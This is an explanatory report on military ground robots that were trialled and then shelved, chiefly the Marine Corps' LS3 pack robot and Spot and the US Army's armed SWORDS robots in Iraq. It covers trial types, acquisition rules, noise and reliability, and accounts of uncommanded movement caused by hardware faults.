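# Military robots that were tried and set aside, and what their rejection predicts for autonomous AI

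## What does a military field trial test, and what does it mean to shelve a robot?

Ground robots, which military documents call unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs), are uncrewed vehicles that move on wheels, tracks or legs. Soldiers use them mostly to look into buildings, tunnels and caves before anyone enters, and to deal with bombs. In *Pandora's Box*, the US Army officer Shay (2010) counted at least 6,000 that the American military had sent to Iraq and Afghanistan, and credited them with saving many lives.

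More ambitious machines have fared worse. Over the past two decades, the US Marine Corps has tried a four-legged robot that carries packs, the US Army has sent robots with machine guns to Iraq and built prototypes of robotic combat vehicles, and Russia has taken an armed tracked robot to Syria. Most of these never reached ordinary units for the job they were built for. The reasons matter beyond robotics because armies are now deciding how much to leave to autonomous AI. These are among the few cases in which soldiers have already worked with machines like these and their superiors have had to decide whether to adopt them.

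### The machine and its operator

Shay divides a robot into sensors, a processor and actuators. The sensors usually include at least one camera, and often a thermal imager, a laser rangefinder or a satellite positioning receiver. The processor is a computer that interprets their data, for example to work out that a wall is one foot ahead. The actuators move the robot and whatever it carries, such as a claw or a gun. A control link, by radio, cable or satellite, carries video to the operator and commands to the robot.

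In teleoperation, a person watches the robot's video and steers continuously. In autonomy, the robot's own software chooses some or all of its actions, such as its route, without a command for each. Many systems fall between the two, such as Shay's example of a teleoperated robot that stops by itself four inches from a wall. The operator can back it away but cannot drive it closer. One machine can also offer several levels of control. The operator of the LS3, the Marines' legged pack robot, could steer it with a joystick, set a point for it to walk to, or have it follow a device on the operator's back (Knotts, 2014, *'America's Battalion,' 'Kings of Battle' conduct Warfighting Lab training at MCTAB*).

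Teleoperation occupies a soldier for each machine and depends on the communications link. Over a distant satellite, Shay calculates, the video takes about a quarter of a second to arrive and the command another quarter to return, so a robot moving at a slow walking pace travels 18 inches before the operator's command reaches it. Local radio avoids the delay, but concrete and steel weaken the signal so much that in towns the operator had to stay within a few dozen yards. Autonomy would ease both problems but requires a much more capable machine. The National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) explained that because surroundings change and maps contain errors, a vehicle cannot rely on satellite positioning alone and has to detect obstacles with its own sensors and plan a path around them.

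Autonomy in driving is separate from autonomy in shooting, since a robot could drive itself across a field and still leave every shot to a person. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 classifies weapon systems by the human's role. With a human "in the loop", the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. With a human "on the loop", the operator can watch and halt an engagement. With a human "out of the loop", the weapon selects and engages targets with no further intervention. The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, so it does not cover a pack robot that follows a Marine through the woods.

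### Kinds of trial, and who decides afterwards

In a field trial, soldiers use a system in realistic conditions, before or instead of a decision to buy it in quantity. People use the word "trial" for several different events, which come roughly in this order.

| Trial | Question | Who decides next |
|---|---|---|
| Technical demonstration | Does the machine do what its engineers designed it to do? | The laboratory or agency that pays for the research |
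| Soldier experiment | What could a unit do with it, and at what cost to the unit? | The service's experimental laboratory, then the requirements office, which sets down what the force needs |
| Safety certification | Can soldiers work beside it safely and, if it carries a weapon, use it lawfully? | Safety, legal and policy reviewers, who can refuse or set conditions |
| Formal operational test | Does it work well enough in realistic conditions to buy in quantity? | The programme executive, who manages the purchase, and the defence leadership and Congress, who control the money |
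| Evaluation in combat | Does it help this unit in this war? | The field commander |

A poor technical demonstration normally leads to more engineering. The formal version of such a demonstration is called developmental testing. Contractors and the government both run these tests to get feedback on a design before production starts, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress.

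Soldier experiments are easier to misread. In 2014 the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory took the LS3 to a large exercise in Hawaii. Knotts describes the laboratory's mission as analysing, modifying or rejecting concepts for the future force. The robot was one of many items being tried out, along with telemedicine, portable chargers and a reorganised rifle company. The officer in charge, Lieutenant Colonel Charles Berry, called the experiment a chance to find "benefits, weaknesses and new capabilities" (Boling, 2014, *Marines test tomorrow's concepts today at RIMPAC*). The laboratory presented the event as a step towards more wargaming, experimentation and capability development. Nobody had promised to buy anything, so a robot that goes no further after such an experiment may still have served its purpose completely.

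Safety certification covers risks to people near the robot. A central worry is uncommanded movement, which is any motion of the robot or its weapon that the operator did not order. Armed systems face further reviews, which Wood and Hamilton (2026) distinguish in *Winning by the Rules*. Lawyers assess whether anyone could use the weapon lawfully. Testers establish what the system can and cannot do. Under Directive 3000.09, senior officials decide whether a system with autonomous functions satisfies Pentagon policy. They must approve a covered system before formal development and again before fielding, though the deputy defence secretary can waive this for urgent military need. Machine learning makes certification and review harder because the directive requires new testing if learning changes how a system operates. Wood and Hamilton point out that such testing can take longer than a developer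 needs to produce the next version.

The formal operational test comes closest to what outsiders imagine a trial to be. Government testers judge whether a system is effective and suitable in realistic conditions before full-rate production. Each military department has its own test organisation, and an independent Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees the work. That office only reports its findings, so the defence secretary can go ahead with full production, and Congress can pay for it, even when the reports describe serious deficiencies. This happened with the F-35 fighter, according to the watchdog group POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*. In February 2026 the office was overseeing just 15 of roughly 110 projects on the "middle tier" pathway, a fast track for prototypes and quick fielding, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push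 to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that staff cuts had left the office's remaining employees with more work than they could handle.

Testing a robot in combat provides the most realistic conditions but the least control over them. The US Army sent three SWORDS robots, each with a machine gun, to Iraq in 2007. A unit there used them for surveillance and guard duty and, according to the project office, had not used the guns in combat. Soldiers could learn something about the robots' driving and video from this, but very little about how the robots would fight.

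No single person or organization in the table can make an army keep a robot, but almost any of them can stop it or fail to pass it on. A laboratory can recommend a robot but has no money to buy hundreds, and a commander who welcomes one may then rotate home.

The Pentagon has been changing who makes these decisions. In 2025 it abolished its joint process for approving requirements (*Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). That November it turned programme executive offices into "portfolio acquisition executives", each the single accountable official for a group of purchases (Lopez 2026, *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success*). In the Army, six of them are replacing a dozen of the old offices (Sherman 2025, *Army identifies leadership slate for sweeping acquisition overhaul*). A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an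 update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and a review every year after that (*Defining Autonomy*, CSIS). The Pentagon also plans to have an Autonomous Warfare Command working by October 2027, and to confer with Congress by the end of December 2026 about giving it acquisition powers of its own (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). If Congress agrees, one headquarters could make several decisions that different people used to make. The American robots that the armed forces set aside between 2007 and early 2025 went through the older system.

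### Urgent requests and programmes of record

A programme of record is a US military project with an approved requirement and its own budget line. That line pays for the routine work that keeps a machine in service. One U.S. Army line for robots in the 2020 budget, for instance, put $1.258 million towards salaries, travel, a comparison of alternatives and work on payloads. The full process is slow. GAO found in 2025 that 79 major defence programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability. Ground robots are smaller purchases than most of those, but the ordinary route is still too slow for a soldier who needs one this year.

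Wartime commanders can instead file an urgent request, and the Pentagon then sets aside its normal requirements process and looks for something it can field within two years. Inside Defense reported a GAO review in which 26 of 30 urgent initiatives had met that goal or expected to. GAO's *Warfighter Support*, a study of urgent requests from the Iraq and Afghanistan wars, found that trouble obtaining funds was the main cause of delay in 11 of 23 cases. GAO also concluded that the Pentagon could not fully assess how well the equipment worked once it had arrived, which makes it harder to argue later for keeping it.

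During those wars the Pentagon had no formal process for moving a successful urgent purchase into permanent service. The effect was still visible years later, when the briefing *Army Ground Robotics Overview* (Mazzara, 2018) listed several small robots, including the Dragon Runner and the FirstLook, as "non-standard equipment", separate from the regular programmes.

A robot that does well in a trial still won't enter regular service without a budget line. The trial machines wear out, the trained operators move to other posts, and nobody has money for spare parts or replacements. The Army's robotics office told *Popular Mechanics* that SWORDS still had technical issues and was "not currently funded". Without funding, units would not have received the robot even if engineers had fixed every fault.

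A formal acquisition pathway doesn't guarantee that a robot will be fielded either. MeriTalk reported that GAO found the middle tier programmes it reviewed were ending without a fieldable capability. The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle spent its early years in experiments to find out whether a programme was feasible. It then entered the middle tier, but the Army halted it in 2025 before choosing a design to produce, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025).

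### What "shelved" covers

In this report, a robot is shelved if units do not receive it for its intended use after a trial. This can happen in several quite different ways.

A military can shelve a robot by putting the prototypes in storage, as the Marine Corps did with the LS3. It can also give soldiers the robot but forbid them to use it for the task that justified building it, or leave the robot unfunded without ever announcing a decision. Both happened to SWORDS, which was first limited to standing guard as an armed robot and then left without funding.

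Cancelling a robot is often no more final than shelving it. When the Army stopped the RCV, it still wanted a robotic vehicle. The Congressional Research Service judged that the Army was moving in a different and less costly direction rather than really cancelling the effort. That August, the Army asked companies about commercial robotic vehicles for a "limited operational assessment", according to Defense Daily's *Army Pursuing New Unmanned Ground Commercial Robotic Vehicle Effort*.

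The last outcome is hard to recognize as rejection because the army formally adopts the robot, and may show it at parades, but then makes little use of it. A list of official cancellations would miss such cases. Russia's Uran-9, which did badly in Syria and entered service anyway, is the closest example.

### Why a rejection does not reveal its cause

A trial's findings, the reasons officials later give for shelving a robot and the actual reasons can all differ, so the worst incident in the trial may not be why the robot was shelved.

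The public record may contain little about why a robot was shelved, as with SWORDS. Shay writes that the Army never publicly stated exactly what happened, and leaves open whether technical problems or policy ended the test. Shay was arguing against armed ground robots and thought the decision wise in either case, so the paper is better evidence that the Army never fully explained the decision than of why the Army made it.

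The RCV's rejection has several possible explanations. Officials objected to paying almost $3 million per vehicle and to depending on one vendor. A year earlier, after an assessment of the off-road driving software, an official had said that industry was "nowhere near where people think". These objections may be connected, because a price that is too high for a vehicle that needs constant supervision might be acceptable for one that drives itself. The official statements don't show which kind of vehicle the decision-makers had in mind. The problem may also have begun long before the trials. GAO describes testing as a "canary in the coal mine" for programmes that began with unrealistic plans, since a test can reveal trouble caused by a promise made years before.

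Studying only rejected robots also creates a selection problem, because even a large number of cases can't show whether a fault was more common among them than among the robots that armies kept. Suppose eight of ten rejected robots lost their control link during trials. If eight of every ten robots that armies kept had lost it too, the fault would not distinguish the two groups. If only two in ten had, it would be a serious candidate for explaining the rejections. These numbers are invented, and nobody has such a tally.

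SWORDS was a Talon robot with a weapon mounted on it, and the unarmed Talon was one of the most popular robots of the same wars. Soldiers kept using the unarmed version even though it too was slow, needed its own operator and relied on a radio that worked poorly through walls. Those shortcomings alone cannot explain why SWORDS was shelved, so the gun must have made a difference. The reason may have been law or policy, or that a fault that merely annoys a bomb-disposal team is dangerous when the robot is carrying a loaded machine gun.

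## Why did the US Marine Corps set aside its legged robots?

The LS3, short for Legged Squad Support System, could carry up to 400 pounds of gear for Marines on foot. By December 2015 it was in storage, and most news reports blamed its noise. The noise was a real problem, but the robot's builders had known about it before they built the LS3. The Marines also put a quieter robot that the same builders made later into storage.

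### From BigDog to the LS3

Marines typically carry 100 to 135 pounds each, according to Popular Science's *Marines Prepare For Future War With Robot Horses And Swimming Trucks*. They often carry it over ground where vehicles cannot follow. In 2003 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the Pentagon, began paying the company Boston Dynamics to develop a walking robot called BigDog.

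*BigDog, the Rough-Terrain Quaduped Robot*, by Raibert, Blankespoor and colleagues at the company, explains how the robot worked. A small two-stroke petrol engine drove a pump, which sent high-pressure oil to four hydraulic cylinders in each leg. About 50 sensors took measurements such as the tilt of the body and the force on each joint. An onboard computer used these readings to place the feet and keep the robot upright, so the operator only had to set a direction and a speed.

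BigDog weighed 240 pounds. It once carried 340 pounds on flat ground, but 110 was more typical, and its longest walk covered 6.2 miles in two and a half hours. Its engineers were still working towards an average of 20 hours between failures. They also described it as "sounding like a motorcycle" and listed remedies: a custom muffler, a four-stroke engine, an enclosure around the engine and pump, and possibly hybrid power.

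In 2008, DARPA asked for a larger successor to BigDog that was capable of "operating quietly as required", according to The Register's *DARPA seeks bigger BigDog petrol packmule robots* (2008). Boston Dynamics won the contract in 2010, worth $32 million over 30 months. Scientific American's *Robot Pack Mule to Carry Loads for G.I.s on the Move* lists the main targets for the robot, called the LS3. It had to carry 400 pounds for 20 miles without refuelling, weigh no more than about 1,250 pounds fully loaded, and make no more than 70 decibels of noise. Marcott's *MIT Spinoff Snags Leggy Contract* reports that Marc Raibert, the company's founder, spoke of taking 50 pounds off each soldier's back, which a 400-pound load would do for eight soldiers.

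DARPA wanted the LS3 to be quiet from the start, but this was not its top priority. *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2012), which shows about $45 million for the robot over three years, lists its "acoustic signature" among the "secondary design considerations", behind the platform, its controls and the way people directed it. This order was reasonable for a research agency, since a quiet robot is useless if it can't stay upright, but it meant that Marines would encounter the robot before anyone had solved the noise problem.

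By September 2012, when the head of the Marine Corps saw a demonstration, the engineers had made the LS3 "roughly 10 times quieter" than at first, and people could hold a conversation beside it, according to *DARPA Shows Off Big Dog Ground Drone to USMC Commandant* (2012). That December, the robot followed a leader, recovered from rolls and obeyed spoken commands in a test at Fort Pickett in Virginia. *Field Testing a Four Legged Robot* (2012), a post about the video of that test, still called it "sort of loud" and said the noise would be a problem for anyone trying to sneak up on an enemy.

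In September 2013 DARPA added $10 million to the contract for an improved LS3, due by the end of March 2015. According to Washington Technology's *Boston Dynamics wins $10M contract to develop new walking robot* (2013), the new version was to be more reliable, easier to use, and better protected against small-arms fire, with a quiet power supply for stealth operations.

### What the Marines found

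Marines first took control of the LS3 in November 2013 at Fort Devens, Massachusetts, more than three years after the contract began. The Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory (2013) called the event a "limited technical assessment". Marines from an infantry battalion learned to control the robot and included it in basic formations and manoeuvres.

The bigger test came in July 2014, during the exercise in Hawaii. Five young infantrymen from one company operated the robot at the Kahuku Training Area, mostly to bring water to platoons in places that all-terrain vehicles could hardly reach. *Meeting LS3* (Dietz, 2014), an article by a Marine sergeant, gives the best account of what they thought of the robot.

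The Marines who used the robot liked it more than its later reputation suggests. Lance Corporal Brandon Dieckmann expected it to stumble around but found it "pretty reliable and pretty rugged". Another operator compared the controls to a video game and said the robot had become like a dog to him. Their company nicknamed it Cujo. When it fell, it could usually get up by itself; otherwise one person could roll it over.

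Dieckmann also estimated that the robot could cross 70 to 80 per cent of the terrain the Marines went through. It had trouble walking across slopes. The estimate is one operator's impression, and nobody has published a measurement, but even 80 per cent is a problem for a machine that has to stay with a squad. If, for example, a route had five difficult stretches and the robot had a 75 per cent chance of crossing each, it would get through all five only about one time in four. Otherwise, the Marines would have to find a way around, help the robot, or leave it behind with the water it was carrying for them.

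Getting the robot to the squad was also awkward. The Marines landed in an MV-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. It didn't have room for both them and the LS3, so they had to collect the robot from another group on the ground.

Dietz reports that the Marines used the LS3 as a "logistical tool" and not a "tactical tool" during the exercise, because it was loud and had trouble with some terrain. But it went on at least one patrol with Marines and came under a simulated mortar attack, according to a list of official videos alongside Dover Air Force Base's *LS3 in action along side 3/3 Marines*.

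DARPA had funded the programme to find out whether a legged robot could carry 350 to 400 pounds, and it had reason to be satisfied with the result. Major Christopher Orlowski, who managed the programme, told Popular Science that its greatest success was meeting the requirements by showing that a legged robot could carry that much.

### The reasons on record

Nearly everything publicly known about the decision comes from one Military.com article, *Marine Corps Shelves Futuristic Robo-Mule Due to Noise Concerns* (Seck, 2015). Its main source on what went wrong is Kyle Olson, a spokesman for the Warfighting Laboratory. Other outlets repeated the story within days, which makes the evidence look broader than it is. In *Marine Corps Sends Robotic Mule To The Glue Factory*, for example, Clark (2015) relied on Seck's reporting for the decision and the reasons behind it.

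Neither the laboratory nor DARPA seems to have released a report with noise measurements, hours of operation or the number of breakdowns. DARPA's short history, *LS3 Pack Mule*, ends with the robot joining Marines in field exercises and doesn't mention the noise or that the robot was put into storage.

Seck reports three problems. The first was the engine, which sounded like a lawnmower. Olson said the Marines took the LS3 as it was, "a loud robot that's going to give away their position". The noise problem is the best supported of the three, because Dietz had reported more than a year earlier, before the Marines had a decision to justify, that noise was restricting what they did with the robot.

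The second problem was repair. Nobody had a clear answer to what a squad should do if the robot broke down. Seck's article gives no further detail, but the difficulty is clear from the design. If the LS3 met its weight target, it weighed about 850 pounds unloaded, too heavy for a squad to carry away. If it used hydraulics like BigDog's, fixing a leg could require aerospace-quality valves and a supply of clean oil. The Marines would also have to carry or abandon its 400-pound load. A squad that plans for a breakdown can't pack much more than it could carry without the robot, which removes part of the reason for bringing it.

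The third problem was fitting the robot into a patrol. In April 2015, Bradford Tousley, who ran the DARPA office responsible for the LS3, briefed an industry conference on what squads still needed from robots. His slides, Tousley (2015), *DARPA Ground Robotics*, show that the robot followed its operator but did not keep a place in the squad's formation, and that the operator had to carry extra equipment to lead it. When someone had to steer a robot directly, at least one squad member became less aware of their surroundings.

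Tousley also quoted young Marines, one of whom asked whether the LS3 could follow them in formation, and another whether it could carry their equipment for detecting roadside bombs. These Marines could imagine using the robot, but the one they had been given did not suit the way they moved. DARPA responded with a new research programme, Squad X, partly to develop robots that could move reliably in squad formations. A later section discusses how units find a role for a robot.

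Money and ownership mattered too. Captain James Pineiro of the Warfighting Laboratory told Seck that reviving the robots would take a new contract and renewed interest from Marine Corps leaders. Google had bought Boston Dynamics about two years earlier, and Hsu reports in *Walking Military Robots Stumble Toward the Future* that Google had said it wanted to move away from military work. So when the DARPA contract ended, no service had offered to pay for the next stage, and Google had little interest in seeking one.

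Noise explains why the Marines would not take the LS3 on quiet patrols, but it doesn't fully explain why they gave up on using it for resupply, which was most of its work in Hawaii and can often be done with a noisy engine. One likely reason is that wheeled vehicles could do much of the same work. Defense Update's *Innovative robotic systems supporting Marines during warfighting experiment in Hawaii* (2014) describes one that the laboratory was testing in the same exercise, a jeep-sized vehicle called GUSS that could drive itself between set points and be operated with the same controller as the LS3. The LS3 was worth using only where the ground was too rough for wheels but passable for the robot, and far enough from an enemy that noise didn't matter. No official cited competition from wheeled vehicles as a reason, but armies later bought wheeled load carriers, and none bought the LS3.

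### How far away could an enemy hear it?

A simple calculation shows why noise is so hard to engineer away. In open air, sound from a small source spreads out in all directions, and its level falls with distance according to

level at distance *r* = level at 1 metre − 20 log₁₀(*r*), with *r* in metres.

If a machine produces 80 decibels at 1 metre, its sound falls to a night-time background level of 35 decibels at about 180 metres. A machine that is 20 decibels quieter reaches that level at about 18 metres. These numbers are illustrative, not measurements of the LS3. In the field, vegetation and soil absorb some of the sound, but the steady beat of an engine can stand out even when it is no louder than its surroundings.

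The formula can also be applied to the claim that the LS3 had become ten times quieter. It is unclear from the published claim whether this meant a tenth of the sound pressure or a tenth of the sound power. A tenth of the pressure is a cut of 20 decibels, which shrinks the distance in the example from 180 metres to 18. A tenth of the power is a cut of 10 decibels, which shrinks it to about 56 metres.

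The contract's limit of 70 decibels is just as hard to interpret, because Scientific American does not give the distance at which it applied. On the same quiet night, an enemy could hear a robot at that limit from about 56 metres away if the noise was measured at 1 metre, or from about 560 metres away if it was measured at 10 metres.

This may be why people described the same machine so differently. The 2012 demonstration showed that two Marines could talk beside it, but a sentry some way off could still hear it coming. Hsu reports that Raibert defended the robot after the news of its storage, saying that each generation had been 10 to 20 times quieter than the one before and that the LS3 was about as quiet as a car or a Humvee. He acknowledged that it was not as quiet as people and animals. That was the comparison that mattered to a squad on foot, because an enemy could detect the patrol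 from as far away as he could hear the robot, however quietly the Marines walked.

### Why Spot did not solve the problem

The improved LS3 with the quiet power supply does not seem to have reached the Marines. No full-sized quiet version appears in accounts of the robot's last two years, and in Hawaii, ten months after the 2013 award, the LS3 was still too loud for tactical use. Seck reports that DARPA and the laboratory used the last of the second contract's money to build a smaller robot, Spot. DARPA also labels Spot as part of the Legged Squad Support programme in its slides.

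Spot weighed 160 pounds and ran on electricity, although its legs were still hydraulic. In September 2015, Marines tried it at Quantico, Virginia, in hills, woods and a mock town, where it entered a building ahead of them to look for threats. In *Four-legged robot runs toward potential future with Marine infantry* (Keenan, 2015), Pineiro said Spot had "exceeded the metrics" the laboratory had set. The article also states that Spot was not intended to be operational.

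Spot was quiet enough, but it could carry only about 40 pounds, a tenth of the LS3's load. It also could not follow anyone by itself, so an operator had to steer it by radio with a laptop and a game controller, from up to 500 metres away. Replacing one LS3 would therefore have taken ten Spots and ten operators. The LS3 carried supplies for a squad of seven to nine Marines, so the operators would have outnumbered the squad.

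The load shrank largely because the power source changed. Carrying 400 pounds required a strong petrol engine, and the engine made the noise (Darrow, 2015, *Why the Marines Don't Want Google's Robot Soldiers in Combat*). Designers could not simply swap the engine for batteries because, according to Tousley's briefing, batteries held only about a tenth as much energy as fossil fuel. Suppose the LS3 burned 30 kilograms of fuel on its 20-mile march. Batteries with the same energy would weigh 300 kilograms, well over the 180 kilograms the robot was supposed to carry. With batteries like these, designers have to accept at least one of a smaller load, a shorter march or a noisy engine.

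A hybrid robot could walk on its engine most of the way and switch to batteries for the last stretch, where it needed to be quiet, but it would have to carry both. Raibert's team had mentioned hybrid power as an option for BigDog, and DARPA's phrase "quietly as required" would have allowed a robot that was quiet only some of the time. There is no sign that Marines ever tried such a version.

The missing autonomy was a different kind of problem because the technology already existed in the LS3, which could follow a leader. Pineiro said only that Spot lacked autonomy "in its current configuration". Pineiro saw Spot as better suited to scouting than to carrying, but thought it needed more autonomy for scouting too. Spot's storage shows that being quiet wasn't enough by itself. The Marines might still have accepted a quiet LS3, since it would have carried more than Spot and been able to follow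 a leader.

### Legged robots since 2015

Most legged robots that armed forces have tried since then have had jobs other than carrying packs. In 2021 officer cadets at a French army school in Brittany ran mock battles with and without a later, commercial model of Spot. The newspaper *Ouest-France* reported that the robot slowed the cadets down but helped to keep them safe. One cadet was "killed" in the urban exercise without the robot but survived when it scouted ahead. In one exercise its battery ran out and the soldiers had to carry it, which they could do because it weighed only about 70 pounds.

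Legged robots have been better suited to guarding bases. Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida began using four-legged robots from the American company Ghost Robotics for patrols in 2021. The objections to the LS3 mostly don't apply on a base, because the robot does not have to hide, a charger and a workshop are close by, and it can walk its own route without having to work alongside a squad.

Some companies have also put guns on legged robots. Ghost Robotics displayed one with a rifle at an army trade show in 2021. The next year, Boston Dynamics and five other makers pledged not to weaponise their robots (*6 robot makers just promised not to weaponize their tech*, Boston Dynamics website). Ghost Robotics did not sign. In 2024 the US Army tested a Ghost Robotics robot with a rifle as a defence against drones, including at a site in Saudi Arabia, and Chinese troops showed a robot dog carrying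 a rifle during an exercise in Cambodia. China included four-legged robots in its military parade in Beijing in September 2025. Such trials and parades show that a robot can carry a gun, but they are weak evidence that ordinary units have found a use for armed robots.

Interest in walking pack robots has continued in China. In January 2022 Chinese state media presented a large electric robot, widely nicknamed the mechanical yak, that they said could carry 160 kilograms, or about 350 pounds. That is close to the load of the LS3, which used a petrol engine. The distance the robot can walk with that load before it needs charging would matter more to a squad. The LS3's target was 20 miles.

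## Why were armed robots sent to Iraq and never allowed to fight?

The Marines tried the LS3 at the job it was built for, but the US Army never did the same with the three SWORDS robots it sent to Iraq in 2007. The robots carried machine guns but sat behind sandbags and did not fire at an enemy. A story soon spread that they had turned their guns on American troops. Nobody close to the project has supported that story, but some part of a SWORDS robot did move without an order, and the people involved have given different accounts of what moved and when.

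### A bomb-disposal robot with a machine gun

The idea of arming the Talon, a bomb-disposal robot, came partly from soldiers. Robert Quinn, who ran the Talon business at Foster-Miller, its Massachusetts maker, said soldiers liked the robot but were losing comrades and wanted weapons on it. The company and Picatinny Arsenal, an Army weapons centre in New Jersey, took six months and about $2 million to produce an armed version, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq*. Each armed robot cost about $200,000. In January 2005 the Army planned to send 18 to Iraq that spring.

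The design combined two existing products, the Talon's chassis and a remote-controlled gun mount with its own cameras. The operator had a 30-pound control unit with a screen and two joysticks, and could work from several hundred metres away. The gun fired only when the operator had identified a target on the video and pressed a button, so in the Pentagon's terms a human was always in the loop. *Special Weapons Observation Remote reconnaissance Direct action System (SWORDS)* (Dean and Zecca, 2006), a briefing by the project's managers at Foster-Miller and Picatinny, gives the mount's range of movement as 30 degrees to either side, so the operator had to turn the whole robot to aim any further round.

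The briefing also gives results from the Army's tests. The Army required 300 hours of reliability, and two test robots reached 584 and 527. SWORDS coped with heat, cold and dust, but it had several problems with radio interference and lost video, which the testers did not count as safety issues. Operators had trouble aligning the sights and tracking targets until they had more training, and they had no way to read the distance to a target.

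Picatinny asked for safety changes too. The robots had sometimes spun out of control, and a weak signal could delay a command by up to eight seconds, according to a Wired article that the blogger jjwiseman (2007) quoted. After the changes, the robot ignored any command that arrived late, the operator had to follow a three-part procedure to arm the gun, and a kill switch could shut the robot down. The engineers also stopped the gun from firing while the robot was driving, because nothing stabilised the mount.

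Dean and Zecca described three main jobs for SWORDS: patrolling the edge of a base every few hours, scouting for troops on foot, and searching ground-floor rooms before soldiers went in. Soldiers had tried these tasks in an assessment that included a mock battle. Combat units were supposed to receive the robot in summer 2006, but the first three reached Iraq in April 2007, and the Army formally approved them for combat that June. These dates come from *Rifle toting robots go into battles in Iraq*, a repost of a *National Defense* magazine article.

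### Behind the sandbags

The robots went to the 3rd Brigade of the 3rd Infantry Division, and early reports were good. Michael Zecca, the Army's manager for SWORDS, told National Defense that soldiers had taken the robots on reconnaissance and street patrols and wanted 20 more. StrategyPage's *The Cylons Among Us* (2007) attributed the request to the brigade's commander. The Army had already authorised another 80.

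The next spring, Quinn described a very different deployment to the magazine's reporter, Magnuson, in *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight*. Quinn said the robots stayed in fixed positions behind sandbags because senior Army leaders were uncomfortable about safety. If a mobile weapon couldn't move, he asked, "why not just put it on a tripod?" Almost a decade later, Magnuson's *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots* reported that by the time the robots arrived, the battlefield commander had ordered them kept in fixed positions, and that they never moved.

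If that is right, the street patrols never took place. The sandbag version is better supported. Quinn was selling the robot and had reason to make its deployment sound more adventurous. AFCEA's *Armed Ground Robots Prepare for Action* reports that Lieutenant Colonel Matt England also said the division used it only for static defence. England, an infantry officer, wrote the Army's requirements for small robots and had opposed sending SWORDS. The request for 20 more may still be genuine, since even a stationary remote-controlled gun spares a soldier from standing at an exposed post.

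### What moved, and when?

The legend that US robots in Iraq turned their guns on their own side began in April 2008 with a short item in *Popular Mechanics*. Kevin Fahey, the Army official responsible for ground combat systems, had told a robotics conference that the gun "started moving when it was not intended to move". The magazine added that the Army had pulled the robots off the battlefield almost immediately. Other outlets repeated the story, most colourfully The Register, whose *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* joked about alert troops putting down a rebellion.

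Fahey soon told Danger Room that SWORDS was still deployed (*Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded (Updated)*, 2008). *Popular Mechanics* then published a clarification, which the blog opswarfare (2008) reprinted. The magazine acknowledged that bloggers had built on its words "yanked" and "pulled off the battlefield". It added that Fahey had given no date for the movement, which could have happened before or after the robots reached Iraq. Foster-Miller called the whole story an urban legend, though its spokeswoman, Cynthia Black, described three real incidents.

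| Account | What moved without a command | When | Cause given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fahey in 2008, reported by Magnuson | The turret | No date | Development too fast for thorough engineering |
| Black in 2008, reported by Danger Room | The whole robot, in one of three cases; the other two are unclear | Before the safety certification of 2006 | A loose wire; a broken solder joint; a motor that overheated on a slope |
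| England in 2009, reported by AFCEA | The weapon | No date | None |
| Magnuson, almost a decade after the deployment | The chassis | At a demonstration for senior officers, shortly before deployment | None |

The incident on the slope is the least worrying. Testers left the robot on a 45-degree hill for two and a half hours, until the motor began to overheat and shut itself off, and the robot slid down. That hill was far steeper than the slopes SWORDS managed in the Army's own tests, which went up to 40 per cent, or about 22 degrees. A bad connection is more serious because it can fail anywhere, and driving over rubble constantly shakes a robot's wiring. Foster-Miller responded by duplicating the wiring on every circuit and double-soldering the joints.

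Accounts of the turret moving and of the chassis moving may describe the same event, since the gun turns with the chassis and someone watching the barrel would say that the gun had moved. The gun mount turned only 30 degrees each way, so it could not have swung round by itself to face troops behind the robot.

The dates are harder to reconcile. In a press release quoted by the online magazine Strange Horizons, Foster-Miller insisted that the robots had made no uncommanded movements since the early tests, in Iraq or anywhere else. But Magnuson's demonstration took place shortly before deployment. Both accounts could be true if the demonstration came before the certification, when the Army already expected to send the robots. Otherwise, one account is wrong or the company left out a fourth incident. Without an incident report from the Army, there is no way to tell.

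The officers had reason to worry, even though no account in the table describes a gun firing by itself or a robot taking aim at soldiers. If a robot turned unexpectedly while its operator was shooting, bullets could go where the operator hadn't aimed.

### Why the Army went no further

Fahey's explanation was that "everybody lost confidence in it". He also feared that one bad accident could keep armed robots out of service for 10 to 20 years. Confining the three robots to sandbagged positions avoided that risk and gave up little.

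Fahey blamed the faults on haste, saying the Army had developed SWORDS under an urgent request that left no time for thorough engineering. The loose wire and the broken joint fit that explanation, but confidence in the robot did not return even after the company fixed both and the robot passed its safety certification.

The armed robots may have been kept from fighting partly because the tests were too short to show that uncommanded movements were rare. Suppose the two test robots ran for a combined 1,111 hours without an uncommanded movement. If such movements occur at random, at a steady rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*), which falls to 5 per cent when λ*T* is about 3. The testers could then rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about one movement every 370 hours. Had the Army bought the other 80 robots and run all 83 for four hours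 a day, a rate just under that limit would have meant nearly one uncommanded movement a day across the fleet, though the true rate may have been far lower.

Strange Horizons suggested another technical cause, that American jammers meant to block radio-controlled bombs were also disrupting the robot's control link. It's plausible, given the interference in the Army's tests, but no official cited jamming as the reason.

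England objected to sending SWORDS into combat because of its mechanical safety and because the training did not work. He told AFCEA that no one had "the remotest idea" how to use a ground robot. Critics quoted in *Gun-toting robots*, another National Defense piece, said a child could disable the robot on a street with a baseball bat or a blanket, and insurgents could throw it into a truck and drive off with it.

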